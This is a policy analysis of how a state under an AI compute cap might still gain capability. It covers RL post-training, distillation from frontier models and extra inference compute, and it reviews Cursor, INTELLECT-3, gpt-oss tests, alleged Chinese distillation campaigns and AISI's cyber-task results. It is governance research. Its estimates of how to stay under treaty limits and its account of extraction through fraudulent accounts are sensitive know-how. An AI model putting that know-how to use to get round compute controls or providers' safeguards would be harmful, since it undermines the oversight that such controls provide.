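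In-house benchmarks can also leak into training. Cursor accidentally included an old copy of its own codebase in the training data for Grok 4.5, a later model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, this gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, so Cursor withheld the score. Nothing suggests that this happened with Composer 2, but outsiders cannot check.

Cursor also has data that few states could collect. It sees what programmers ask its product to do, and it designed its RL tasks to match those requests. It also deploys new versions of Composer and uses customers' reactions as the reward for further training, sometimes releasing several improved versions in a day. A state could partly replace this data with synthetic tasks, which need only public code and tests, or it could require domestic software companies to share their data. For most other professions, no one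 has published a comparable method.

When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. This suggests that Kimi K2.5 was not enough for Cursor's ambitions. In June, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the new model would be similar in size to OpenAI's and Anthropic's and would not be limited to programming. If FLOP is the right measure, ten times Composer 2.5's total is about 4 × 10^26, or 400 times the cap that Miotti and MIRI propose.

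Cursor's decision to put much of a large budget into a new, larger base model is weak evidence that RL on Kimi had reached its limit. SpaceX, which was acquiring Cursor, had a very large cluster to offer, and Cursor had faced criticism for relying on a Chinese base. Cursor also planned to keep releasing models of Composer's size. But the *Composer 2 Technical Report* had already noted that Composer was probably smaller than closed models of similar ability, and Cursor expected the larger model to be a major advance.

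The first result of the partnership was Grok 4.5, released in July 2026. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained it with far more compute and on a much broader mix of material, including trillions of tokens of Cursor's data on how people and agents use code and software tools. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI claimed that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, but not its rivals' largest and latest models.

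### INTELLECT-3

A much smaller project better shows what a state could do with modest resources. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect further trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model from Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The company used supervised fine-tuning followed by RL on up to 512 H200s, Nvidia chips similar to the H100. The tasks covered mathematics, code, science, logic, software engineering and online research.

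The finished model scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME and 88.0% on the 2025 version. It beat DeepSeek's leading models and matched GLM-4.6, a newer Z.ai model more than three times its size. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scored 69.3%, 8% better than Z.ai's post-trained version of the same base model.

Because both models came from the same pretraining, the comparison with Z.ai's version shows that an outside team can post-train a base model better than the company that made it, at least on some tests. It also shows how much of the benefit of post-training the original developer has usually already obtained. R1-Zero improved so much on AIME because DeepSeek began with a model that had never had reasoning training. A state that downloads a finished reasoning model gets most of that gain without doing the training itself, and any further training it does adds a smaller gain.

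If the 512 chips ran at 2 to 5% of their peak speed, as R1-Zero's probably did, each month of RL took about 3 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, a state could run a similar project for at least a month within MIRI's limit. Prime Intellect may have used its chips more efficiently because it ran generation and training asynchronously, in which case the total would be higher.

Prime Intellect also released its training software, its recipe and its collection of RL environments, which open-weight developers usually keep private. The software sorts problems by how often the model solves them, adjusts the mix as the model improves, and discards problems that the model always solves or always fails. A state with competent engineers could copy all of this, although its rivals could use the public environments too.

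AIME and LiveCodeBench are well-known public tests. Prime Intellect published its test setup so that others could reproduce the scores, but reproducing them can't show whether the model would do as well on unfamiliar problems. INTELLECT-3 is good evidence that further training can improve mathematics and contest programming with little compute, but much weaker evidence that a state could approach the frontier in general.

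### OpenAI's attempt to strengthen gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable an outsider could make the model in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as strong as possible in the two fields. These versions still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Neither they nor o3 reached "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety rules require stronger safeguards. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what was possible in biology, but it did not much advance what open models could do overall.

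OpenAI had more RL experience than almost any state would have, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) stresses that the test used its own advanced training system. The result is a useful contrast to Composer because even an expert developer could not raise this base model to the level of a leading closed model of the same year in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, the reason may be that RL adds factual knowledge poorly. That explanation fits cybersecurity less well, because a program can check many results there, so the base model may also have been too weak.

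OpenAI wanted to release the model, and a small gain made the release easier to justify, just as a large gain helps Cursor sell its product. The study also used a base model from 2025, gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2.5 scores about 7 points higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the same effort applied to a 2026 open-weight model could produce a more capable model.

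## Training open models on the outputs of frontier models

OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss suggests that even expert RL can't fully make up for what a base model lacks. Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher, is another source of ability. In early 2025 DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller open models this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, they outperformed the versions their original developers had post-trained.

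R1's weights were public, so anyone could have done the same. A capped state would gain more from the best closed models, but it can copy only what their owners let customers see.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The classic form of distillation trains the student to assign the same probabilities as the teacher, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

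loss = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v) × log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

Here t runs over the positions in the text and v over the vocabulary, while p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at that position. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss at that position is about 0.085, and it would be zero only if the two sets of probabilities matched. DistilBERT, an early example cited in the joint post by Google DeepMind and Epoch AI writers, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

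This method requires the teacher's weights or an interface that returns probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text, or at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

A developer without that access can fine-tune the student on answers the teacher has written:

loss = −Σ_t log p_S(y_t)

y_t is the token that the teacher actually wrote. If it wrote the first of the three tokens above, the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and the student learns nothing about how likely the teacher considered the other two. The developer makes up for this with a large number of examples. An ordinary paid interface is enough, and so is a copy of somebody else's conversations with the teacher.

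Fine-tuning on answers has a weakness that *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls a train-test mismatch. The student is trained to predict the next token of text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training never covered.

On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch by training the student on its own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher's probabilities for the same tokens serve as grades:

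reward for y_t = log p_T(y_t) − log p_S(y_t)

In the three-token example, a student that picks the first token gets a reward of +0.34, and one that picks the third gets −0.69. Training then proceeds much as in RL, but every token has its own reward. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) explains that this reduces a KL divergence in which the student's and teacher's roles are reversed.

Grading only the tokens that the student picked also reduces the amount of data needed from the teacher. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, comparing all the probabilities for a 10,000-token attempt would require a billion numbers from the teacher instead of 10,000. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise that compares only the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probabilities.

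| Method | What the developer needs from the teacher | Is an ordinary paid interface enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | No |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Written text | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | The probability of each token the student wrote | Rarely |

A customer can still ask a closed model to grade the student model's answers in words, then use the grades as rewards for ordinary RL. This gives only one score per answer, but it works for writing and other tasks that no program can check.

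### What distillation costs

Suppose a state buys 600,000 reasoning traces, meaning solutions with the working written out, and that they average 10,000 tokens. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on all of them once takes:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × 600,000 × 10,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

If the state instead trained the same student with RL, it might give it 5.3 million attempts, as many as R1-Zero had. At 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per attempt and 10 operations per parameter per token, that would take 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 6 to 12 times as much as training on the traces. Both estimates leave out attention, and a second pass through the traces would double the estimate for training on them.

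The fine-tuning would use about 1% of MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, could finish it in one to two days.

Generating the traces also takes computation, about 4 × 10^20 FLOP for a teacher of DeepSeek-V3's size. If the teacher is a closed model, its owner does that computation and charges for it. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the traces would cost $90,000. Developers who rely more heavily on teachers use more compute. According to the joint post, generating synthetic text with GPT-4o for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget.

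The two students in the worked example wouldn't necessarily end up with the same score. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites Alibaba's report that, for its Qwen3 models, on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of RL and gave better results. The American company Thinking Machines Lab then replicated the finding, as it describes in *On-Policy Distillation*. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* gives the totals as 1,800 GPU-hours for distillation to reach 70% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 17,920 for RL.

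On-policy distillation saves computation by needing fewer tokens, since each token takes more computation than in RL. At 10 operations per parameter, RL on a student of 8 billion parameters takes 80 billion operations per token. On-policy distillation replaces the frozen reference copy with the teacher, and a teacher of 32 billion parameters raises the total to 128 billion. But Ord calculates that RL with right-or-wrong scores gives the student at most one bit per attempt. If each token in a reasoning trace carried only half a bit, the 600,000 traces would provide about 375 megabytes, several hundred times what R1-Zero could have received from all its attempts.

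These costs exclude training the teacher model, as do most rules for counting compute. A state that distils from a frontier model gets some of the benefit of a training run that may have used many times the compute allowed under the state's own cap.

### The extraction campaigns

Most companies that sell closed models forbid customers from using the outputs to train competing models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this in 2025, after R1's release (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic made much more detailed allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

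Anthropic described what each company seemed to want from Claude. DeepSeek's accounts asked it to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against rubrics. The reasoning could be used for fine-tuning and the grades as rewards for RL. Moonshot's accounts focused on coding, data analysis and agents that use tools or operate a computer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

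In September 2026 Anthropic made larger claims, this time about seven Chinese companies, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
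| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million from May to July |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, gave those customers Claude's answers and saved the answers for training. The counts cover different periods, so they don't show which company relied most on Claude. They also overlap with an earlier claim that Lawfare reports Anthropic made to US lawmakers, of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba's operators between 22 April and 5 June.

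Other American companies described similar activity. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models in a 12 February letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI said that Chinese developers had moved beyond copying reasoning and now combined generated data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences. Just Security notes that Google's security researchers documented extraction attempts against Gemini.

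*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, calls distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

China's government rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The accused companies have said much less. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. DeepSeek's paper on R1 had already described the answers from OpenAI's models in V3's pretraining text as unintended.

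Distillation is common and often legitimate, and American developers use it on Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines would not have needed false accounts. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the February accusations as part of a long argument over the line between standard practice and fraud.

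### How much it explains of Chinese progress

Anthropic can see the traffic on its own servers, so its counts of exchanges are probably the most reliable part of its account. Its attribution to particular companies is harder to check. Anthropic says it matched network addresses, payment methods and other account data, in some cases to named researchers, and that industry partners corroborated some of the findings. Outsiders have not seen most of this evidence, and they know even less about how much of the material the companies trained on or how much it improved their models.

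The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, is also concerned about distillation but cautious about its effects. Its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that the counts come from the accusing companies and have not been independently verified. It recognises real Chinese engineering gains and notes that they can't be distinguished from gains due to copying by benchmark scores alone.

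The government advisory has errors or ambiguities of its own. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving models of that class, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Z.ai abandoned. The agencies may have other evidence, but the public record doesn't resolve the difference.

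Distillation could also have supplied only a small share of the companies' pretraining data. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, they would contain 34 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text used to pretrain Kimi K2. At the same average, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens, perhaps 4% of those used to train Qwen3-235B. These volumes are large for post-training, however, since even Moonshot's February total is several times the number of traces in the worked example.

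R1-Zero is the best evidence that Chinese developers can make large gains without a teacher model. Its base model may have learned something from text on the web that came from OpenAI's models, but that can't account for the large rise in its AIME score during RL. SCSP's chart of scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index is weak evidence against the idea that copying alone kept Chinese companies close. The gap between the leading American and Chinese models grew from about 3 points when R1 came out to about 9 by November 2025, even though the US agencies describe distillation throughout that time. This evidence is weak because the leading American models were also improving quickly.

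Anthropic argues that China's rapid AI advances "depend in significant part" on American models. It uses this argument to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported, so it has an interest in a high estimate of that dependence. The argument is more persuasive for particular skills than for Chinese progress as a whole. Anthropic reports that Z.ai collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American company's model shortly before releasing GLM-5.3. The US government's AI testing centre later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cyber, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. But nobody has published a version of GLM-5.3 trained without the copied data, which would show how much of its hacking skill came from the American model.

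### Where imitation stops

The methods described above train the student to match the teacher, so a perfect result is a copy. Some students still do better than a particular teacher in limited ways, because a developer can discard the teacher's wrong answers before fine-tuning or combine several teachers. According to Hugging Face, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised models, each trained separately for one field. A capped state could similarly run RL on several copies of a downloaded model, one for each field, and then distil them into a single model, though the gains would still come from the RL.

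*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses two versions of a teacher model, from before and after RL. The student learns from the difference between them instead of imitating the finished teacher. A state could therefore try running RL on a small model and transferring the improvement to a much larger one. It would need the weights of both versions of the small model, which it would have if it had done the RL itself. Again, the new ability would come from the teacher's RL.

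Like RL, on-policy distillation depends on what the student already does. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the loss strongly penalises text the teacher finds improbable, but hardly penalises the student for never using one of the teacher's methods. If the student never writes the first step of a good solution, the teacher cannot reward it. Fine-tuning on the teacher's own answers first can introduce the method, and on-policy training can then make the student use it more reliably.

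Gains on the subjects in the training data do not always carry over to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned Gemma on a Qwen model's solutions. GLM-5.2 also did much worse relative to Claude on CAISI's private programming test than on public science questions. One would expect this if imitation had helped most on familiar kinds of question, but other tuning towards well-known tests would have the same effect.

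Anthropic reports the opposite from its own research. It says that training on copied reasoning improved student models in many fields, including biology and cybersecurity, even when the training data contained little on those subjects, but it gives no figures. The results may also depend on the teacher, since reasoning from a frontier model is probably more useful than solutions from a 14-billion-parameter one. For example, training on R1's reasoning did extend what a small model could solve in Yue and colleagues' tests.

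The owners of closed models can also reduce what student models learn by hiding the reasoning behind each answer. A 200-token answer reveals little about the 10,000 tokens of reasoning that may have produced it. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, although it says several Chinese companies found ways to recover some of the original.

Anthropic announced stronger defences on 12 October. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that they cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The defences include software that blocks suspicious requests (with a reported false-positive rate below 0.1%), limits on moving reasoning between accounts, and bans for repeat offenders. Only Anthropic has measured the effect so far. If Chinese models fell further behind over the following months, that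 would be some evidence that distillation had mattered, though new chips or algorithms could hide the effect.

A large percentage cut may still leave enough data to train a useful student model. If it applied evenly to the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain. Even the low end is more than twice the 600,000 in the worked example, though the remaining exchanges might contain less reasoning. Distillers can also buy legitimate users' conversations or go to another company. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up on extracting cyber skills from Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. One company's defence does little to prevent frontier capabilities from being copied if another company sells a similarly capable model without it.

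### What a capped state could gain

If only some states accept a cap, distillation is one of the cheapest ways for those states to follow the ones that don't. A state could pay for several hundred thousand answers from a new foreign model, train an open-weight model on them, and stay far below MIRI's limit. MiniMax's change of target within a day suggests that a prepared developer can start collecting data almost as soon as a better teacher appears. The state would repeat the process with each new teacher, but it would remain behind because it couldn't start until the teacher was available.

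That state would also depend on foreign companies or governments that could cut off its access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its strongest models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, aren't available to the general public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil either of them. If an uncapped country kept its best models to itself, other states would have only older or weaker models to train on. An ally might instead license its models' outputs for training, which would give the capped state full reasoning traces without proxies or false accounts.

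If every major state accepted the cap, states could still use the existing closed models as teachers to close much of the gap between open and closed models. They could also train smaller models to do more of what frontier models can do. That would weaken verification, because a student with 32 billion parameters can run on hardware far below the 16-chip threshold for monitoring. But once the students had caught up, more copying would add little unless somebody improved a teacher by RL or another method that the treaty still allowed.

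## Buying ability with computation at the time of use

Even a state that could do no further training could get better answers from a downloaded model by using more computation on each problem, and none of that computation would count toward the cap.

The simplest way to use more computation is a longer chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model can check its work and try another approach, but it has to write the tokens one after another. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a chain of ten million tokens would take more than a day. Separate attempts can instead run at the same time, and a vote or a checker then picks an answer. In tree search, a program extends several partial solutions, drops the ones that look weak and continues from the rest. Parallel agents are copies of a model that each work on part of a job. Test-time training trains the model on a single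 problem while trying to solve it.

Game programs used some of these methods long before language models did. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) recounts that IBM's Deep Blue evaluated more than a hundred million chess positions a second, and that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played Go far better with tree search than its neural network did alone. Language models gained less at first because early models' attempts were mostly poor and checking an answer was often about as hard as producing it.

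### Repeated sampling

The formula for a group of RL attempts also applies here. With k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, a hundred attempts give:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 1 − 0.133 ≈ 87%

This is the problem's pass@100, also called coverage. On average only two of the hundred answers are right, and someone still has to find them. A perfect checker, such as a complete set of software tests, turns 87% coverage into 87% success. But most checkers also pass some wrong answers. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the user picks at random from the answers it accepts. For the same problem:

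| Wrong answers accepted (f) | Success with 100 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 84% | 95% |
| 1% | 64% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% | 29% |

At 5%, the checker accepts about five wrong answers along with the two right ones, so the user picks a right one about two times in seven. Further attempts don't help because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. The limit is:

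p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Harder problems need better checkers. If the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, at most about 9% of the accepted answers will be correct.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of repeated sampling on real software bugs. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs in the SWE-bench Lite test with one attempt per bug, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. If the model had had a 15.9% chance per attempt on every bug, it would have fixed practically all of them in 250 attempts, so its chance on many of the remaining 44% must have been close to zero.

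### Choosing among the answers

A majority vote needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. In the 2% example, the right answer gets about two votes in a hundred, so it loses to any wrong answer that the model gives three times.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested voting with gpt-oss-120b in a competition that set 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems and allowed five hours on a single H100. With eight attempts per problem, the system solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, and 42 in its best run. According to the organisers, at least one of 20 attempts was right on about 45.5 problems, and at least one of 100 on about 49. The model could therefore solve nearly every problem occasionally, but voting often failed to pick the right answer. Part of the gap between the voting score and the organisers' figures arises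 because voting used only eight attempts.

Votes are worth less when a model keeps making the same mistake. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two attempts, N attempts are worth only this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation ρ between the attempts' errors is 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones. Nitarach tried to lower the correlation by giving the attempts different instructions, but none of the mixtures reliably improved the score. Nitarach attributes this to the errors already being uncorrelated, since every measured ρ was negative. But the negative values don't support that explanation, because the formula used to estimate ρ always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts at a problem when some succeed and others fail. Why varying the instructions didn't reliably help is therefore still unknown.

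The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems with eight attempts per problem but only 26 with 32 attempts, because each attempt had less time. On fixed hardware, more attempts did not make up for a weaker model.

Better selection among a model's answers can make a large difference. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, ran gpt-oss-120b on the six problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The model wrote 5,000 candidate programs for each part of each problem. It also wrote programs to generate test inputs and others to check that those inputs were valid. The system ran every candidate on the tests and grouped those that gave identical outputs. The model then compared pairs of candidates from different groups, and the system submitted programs from the groups that won most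 often.

This method scored 447 points out of 600, enough for a gold medal. Picking at random from the same programs scored 300, and favouring programs with the most common outputs scored 314. With 50 programs per part instead of 5,000, the full method scored 332. The contest's official graders also helped, because the rules allow 50 scored submissions per problem, but few real tasks come with such a grader.

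Even if every program had used the maximum of 120,000 tokens and every problem had 12 parts, the most that any had, writing the programs would have taken about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting attention. That is less than 0.01% of the compute OpenAI used to train the model.

### Longer attempts

AISI has measured how much models gain from longer attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models across seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. When an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older part with a summary. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the model could also submit an answer, revise it and submit again.

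| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
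| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

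The scoring was also generous. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to know which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but 9 when it was not. A state working on a question with no known answer should expect a gain closer to the lower figure, or smaller.

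Gains were steadier on long cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. If such a run succeeded 2% of the time and success were easy to recognise, the state would spend about $500 per success.

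AISI also estimated that the cyber tasks the best models complete 80% of the time grew from about 2 hours of human work to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's early results suggest that the number of tokens needed grows roughly in line with human working time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. Processing a billion tokens with a model of Kimi K2.5's size would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, excluding attention, which is far less than any training run the proposed caps would forbid.

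All the models in these tests were closed. AISI and Irregular found that the ability to use 10 to 50 times the usual token budget appeared in models released since November 2025. The best open-weight models of mid-2026 match closed models from around November 2025 or slightly later, so they can probably use large budgets too. But newer models gained more from the same extra tokens, so a capped state could not close the gap with an uncapped rival just by matching its token budget on each task.

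### What extra inference is worth in training compute

To decide whether inference can replace a forbidden training run, a state needs to know how much training would give the same improvement. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses estimates from 2021 and 2023 in which ten times more inference was worth about three to ten times more pretraining. He suggests a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

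effective gain = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

This roughly matches the rate he used to compare RL with pretraining, which was 1,000 times more inference for 100 times more training. By the rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its normal inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

If a model of Kimi K2.5's size used 1,000 times as many tokens on a problem that normally takes 10,000, it would generate ten million tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at 10% of their peak speed could do this in about seven minutes if the work were split into parallel attempts. A cluster too small to be monitored under Scher and colleagues' proposal could therefore produce individual answers this way. The total computation would depend on how many problems needed it.

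The evidence for the rule is old, but more recent tests show that inference can be very effective over a limited range. With 100 times more inference, o1's score on AIME rose from 20% to 80%. Ord finds very similar gains for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of that test and for several OpenAI models on a set of abstract puzzles. If the 0.7 rule held in these cases, the same rise would have required 25 times more pretraining. With other combinations of model, method and test, scores rise more slowly or level off below 80%.

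The rule can fail badly, as it did on HealthBench. It implies that using 600 times more tokens should be worth about 90 times more pretraining, but the average gain was 0.3 points. Ord expects that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference would waste most of it unless researchers found better ways to use it. Even simple tasks can take a lot of inference. Ord told 80,000 Hours in an interview that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve one puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes.

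### Training on a single problem

Test-time training changes a model's weights as it works, so it can learn from failed attempts. With a fixed model, a failed attempt helps the next one only if someone puts its lessons into the prompt. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used RL to train gpt-oss-120b separately on individual problems in mathematics, programming and biology. Each run cost about $500 and had 50 steps of 512 attempts, and new attempts usually started from promising earlier solutions.

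Ordinary RL tries to raise the average score. Here only the best attempt matters, so the method instead tries to raise:

J = log of the average of e^(β × score)

As β grows, the best attempt counts for more and more. Suppose four attempts score 0, 1, 1 and 1.2. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.71, +0.43, +0.43 and +0.85, so it reinforces the two ordinary attempts as well as the best one. The new objective with β = 10 gives −1.00, −0.57, −0.57 and +2.15, and reinforces only the best. (The real method adds a penalty for drifting from the original model and adjusts β as it goes.)

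The system lowered the best known upper bound on a 1955 problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős to 0.380876, from the 0.380924 set by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a closed system. The best of 25,600 ordinary samples from gpt-oss-120b also beat AlphaEvolve's record, with 0.380906. The trained system did much better than sampling in a contest to speed up a program for AI chips. Its program ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,390 for the best of 25,600 samples. The system did not beat AlphaEvolve on another mathematics problem, or the best human on a second chip program.

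Reusing earlier solutions contributed more than the training. In a separate comparison on the first chip program, sampling alone reached a runtime of 5,352 microseconds and training alone reached 5,274. Reusing earlier solutions without training reached 2,061, and the full method reached 1,203. The method also needs a score that shows partial progress, so it can't improve step by step on a problem whose answers are only right or wrong.

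Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, gave the model written notes instead of changing its weights. The notes recorded which ideas had worked and which errors to avoid, and the model read them before new attempts. This method beat the published test-time training results on five mathematical tasks. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the method used 4 to 6 × 10^18 FLOP per task, compared with 26 to 33 × 10^18 for test-time training.

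The margins were small. On the Erdős problem, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380862 with notes and 0.380876 with training. Liu and colleagues also took the training results from earlier papers instead of running both methods side by side. In two of their nine comparisons, search without notes or training did slightly better than the published training result. For problems like these, the search and a reliable score seem to matter more than changing the weights.

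The difference matters more under a treaty, because test-time training changes parameters and so counts as training under Scher and colleagues' definition, while search with notes does not. Either method could easily stay under a limit. By the rule of 8 operations per active parameter, a gpt-oss-120b run of the kind Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, so a state could do about 5,000 of them before reaching MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. Models with more active parameters need more computation. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained only a small model to suggest strategies and used a larger model with fixed weights to turn them into complete programs.

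### Where more computation adds little

The strongest results come from competitive programming, speeding up chip code, finding mathematical constructions and hacking exercises. A computer can score an attempt at any of these within minutes, and hundreds of attempts can run at once.

Long tasks in which each step depends on the last are harder. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, an attempt succeeds only 0.6% of the time. Reaching 87% coverage would take about 340 full attempts, or 34,000 steps. If the model could check each step and redo only the failed ones, it would finish after about 105 steps on average. Extra computation can therefore help with a long task if errors show up early, as they often do in programming, but repeating the whole task is very wasteful. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that splitting a token budget among separate attempts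 helped least on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a software project.

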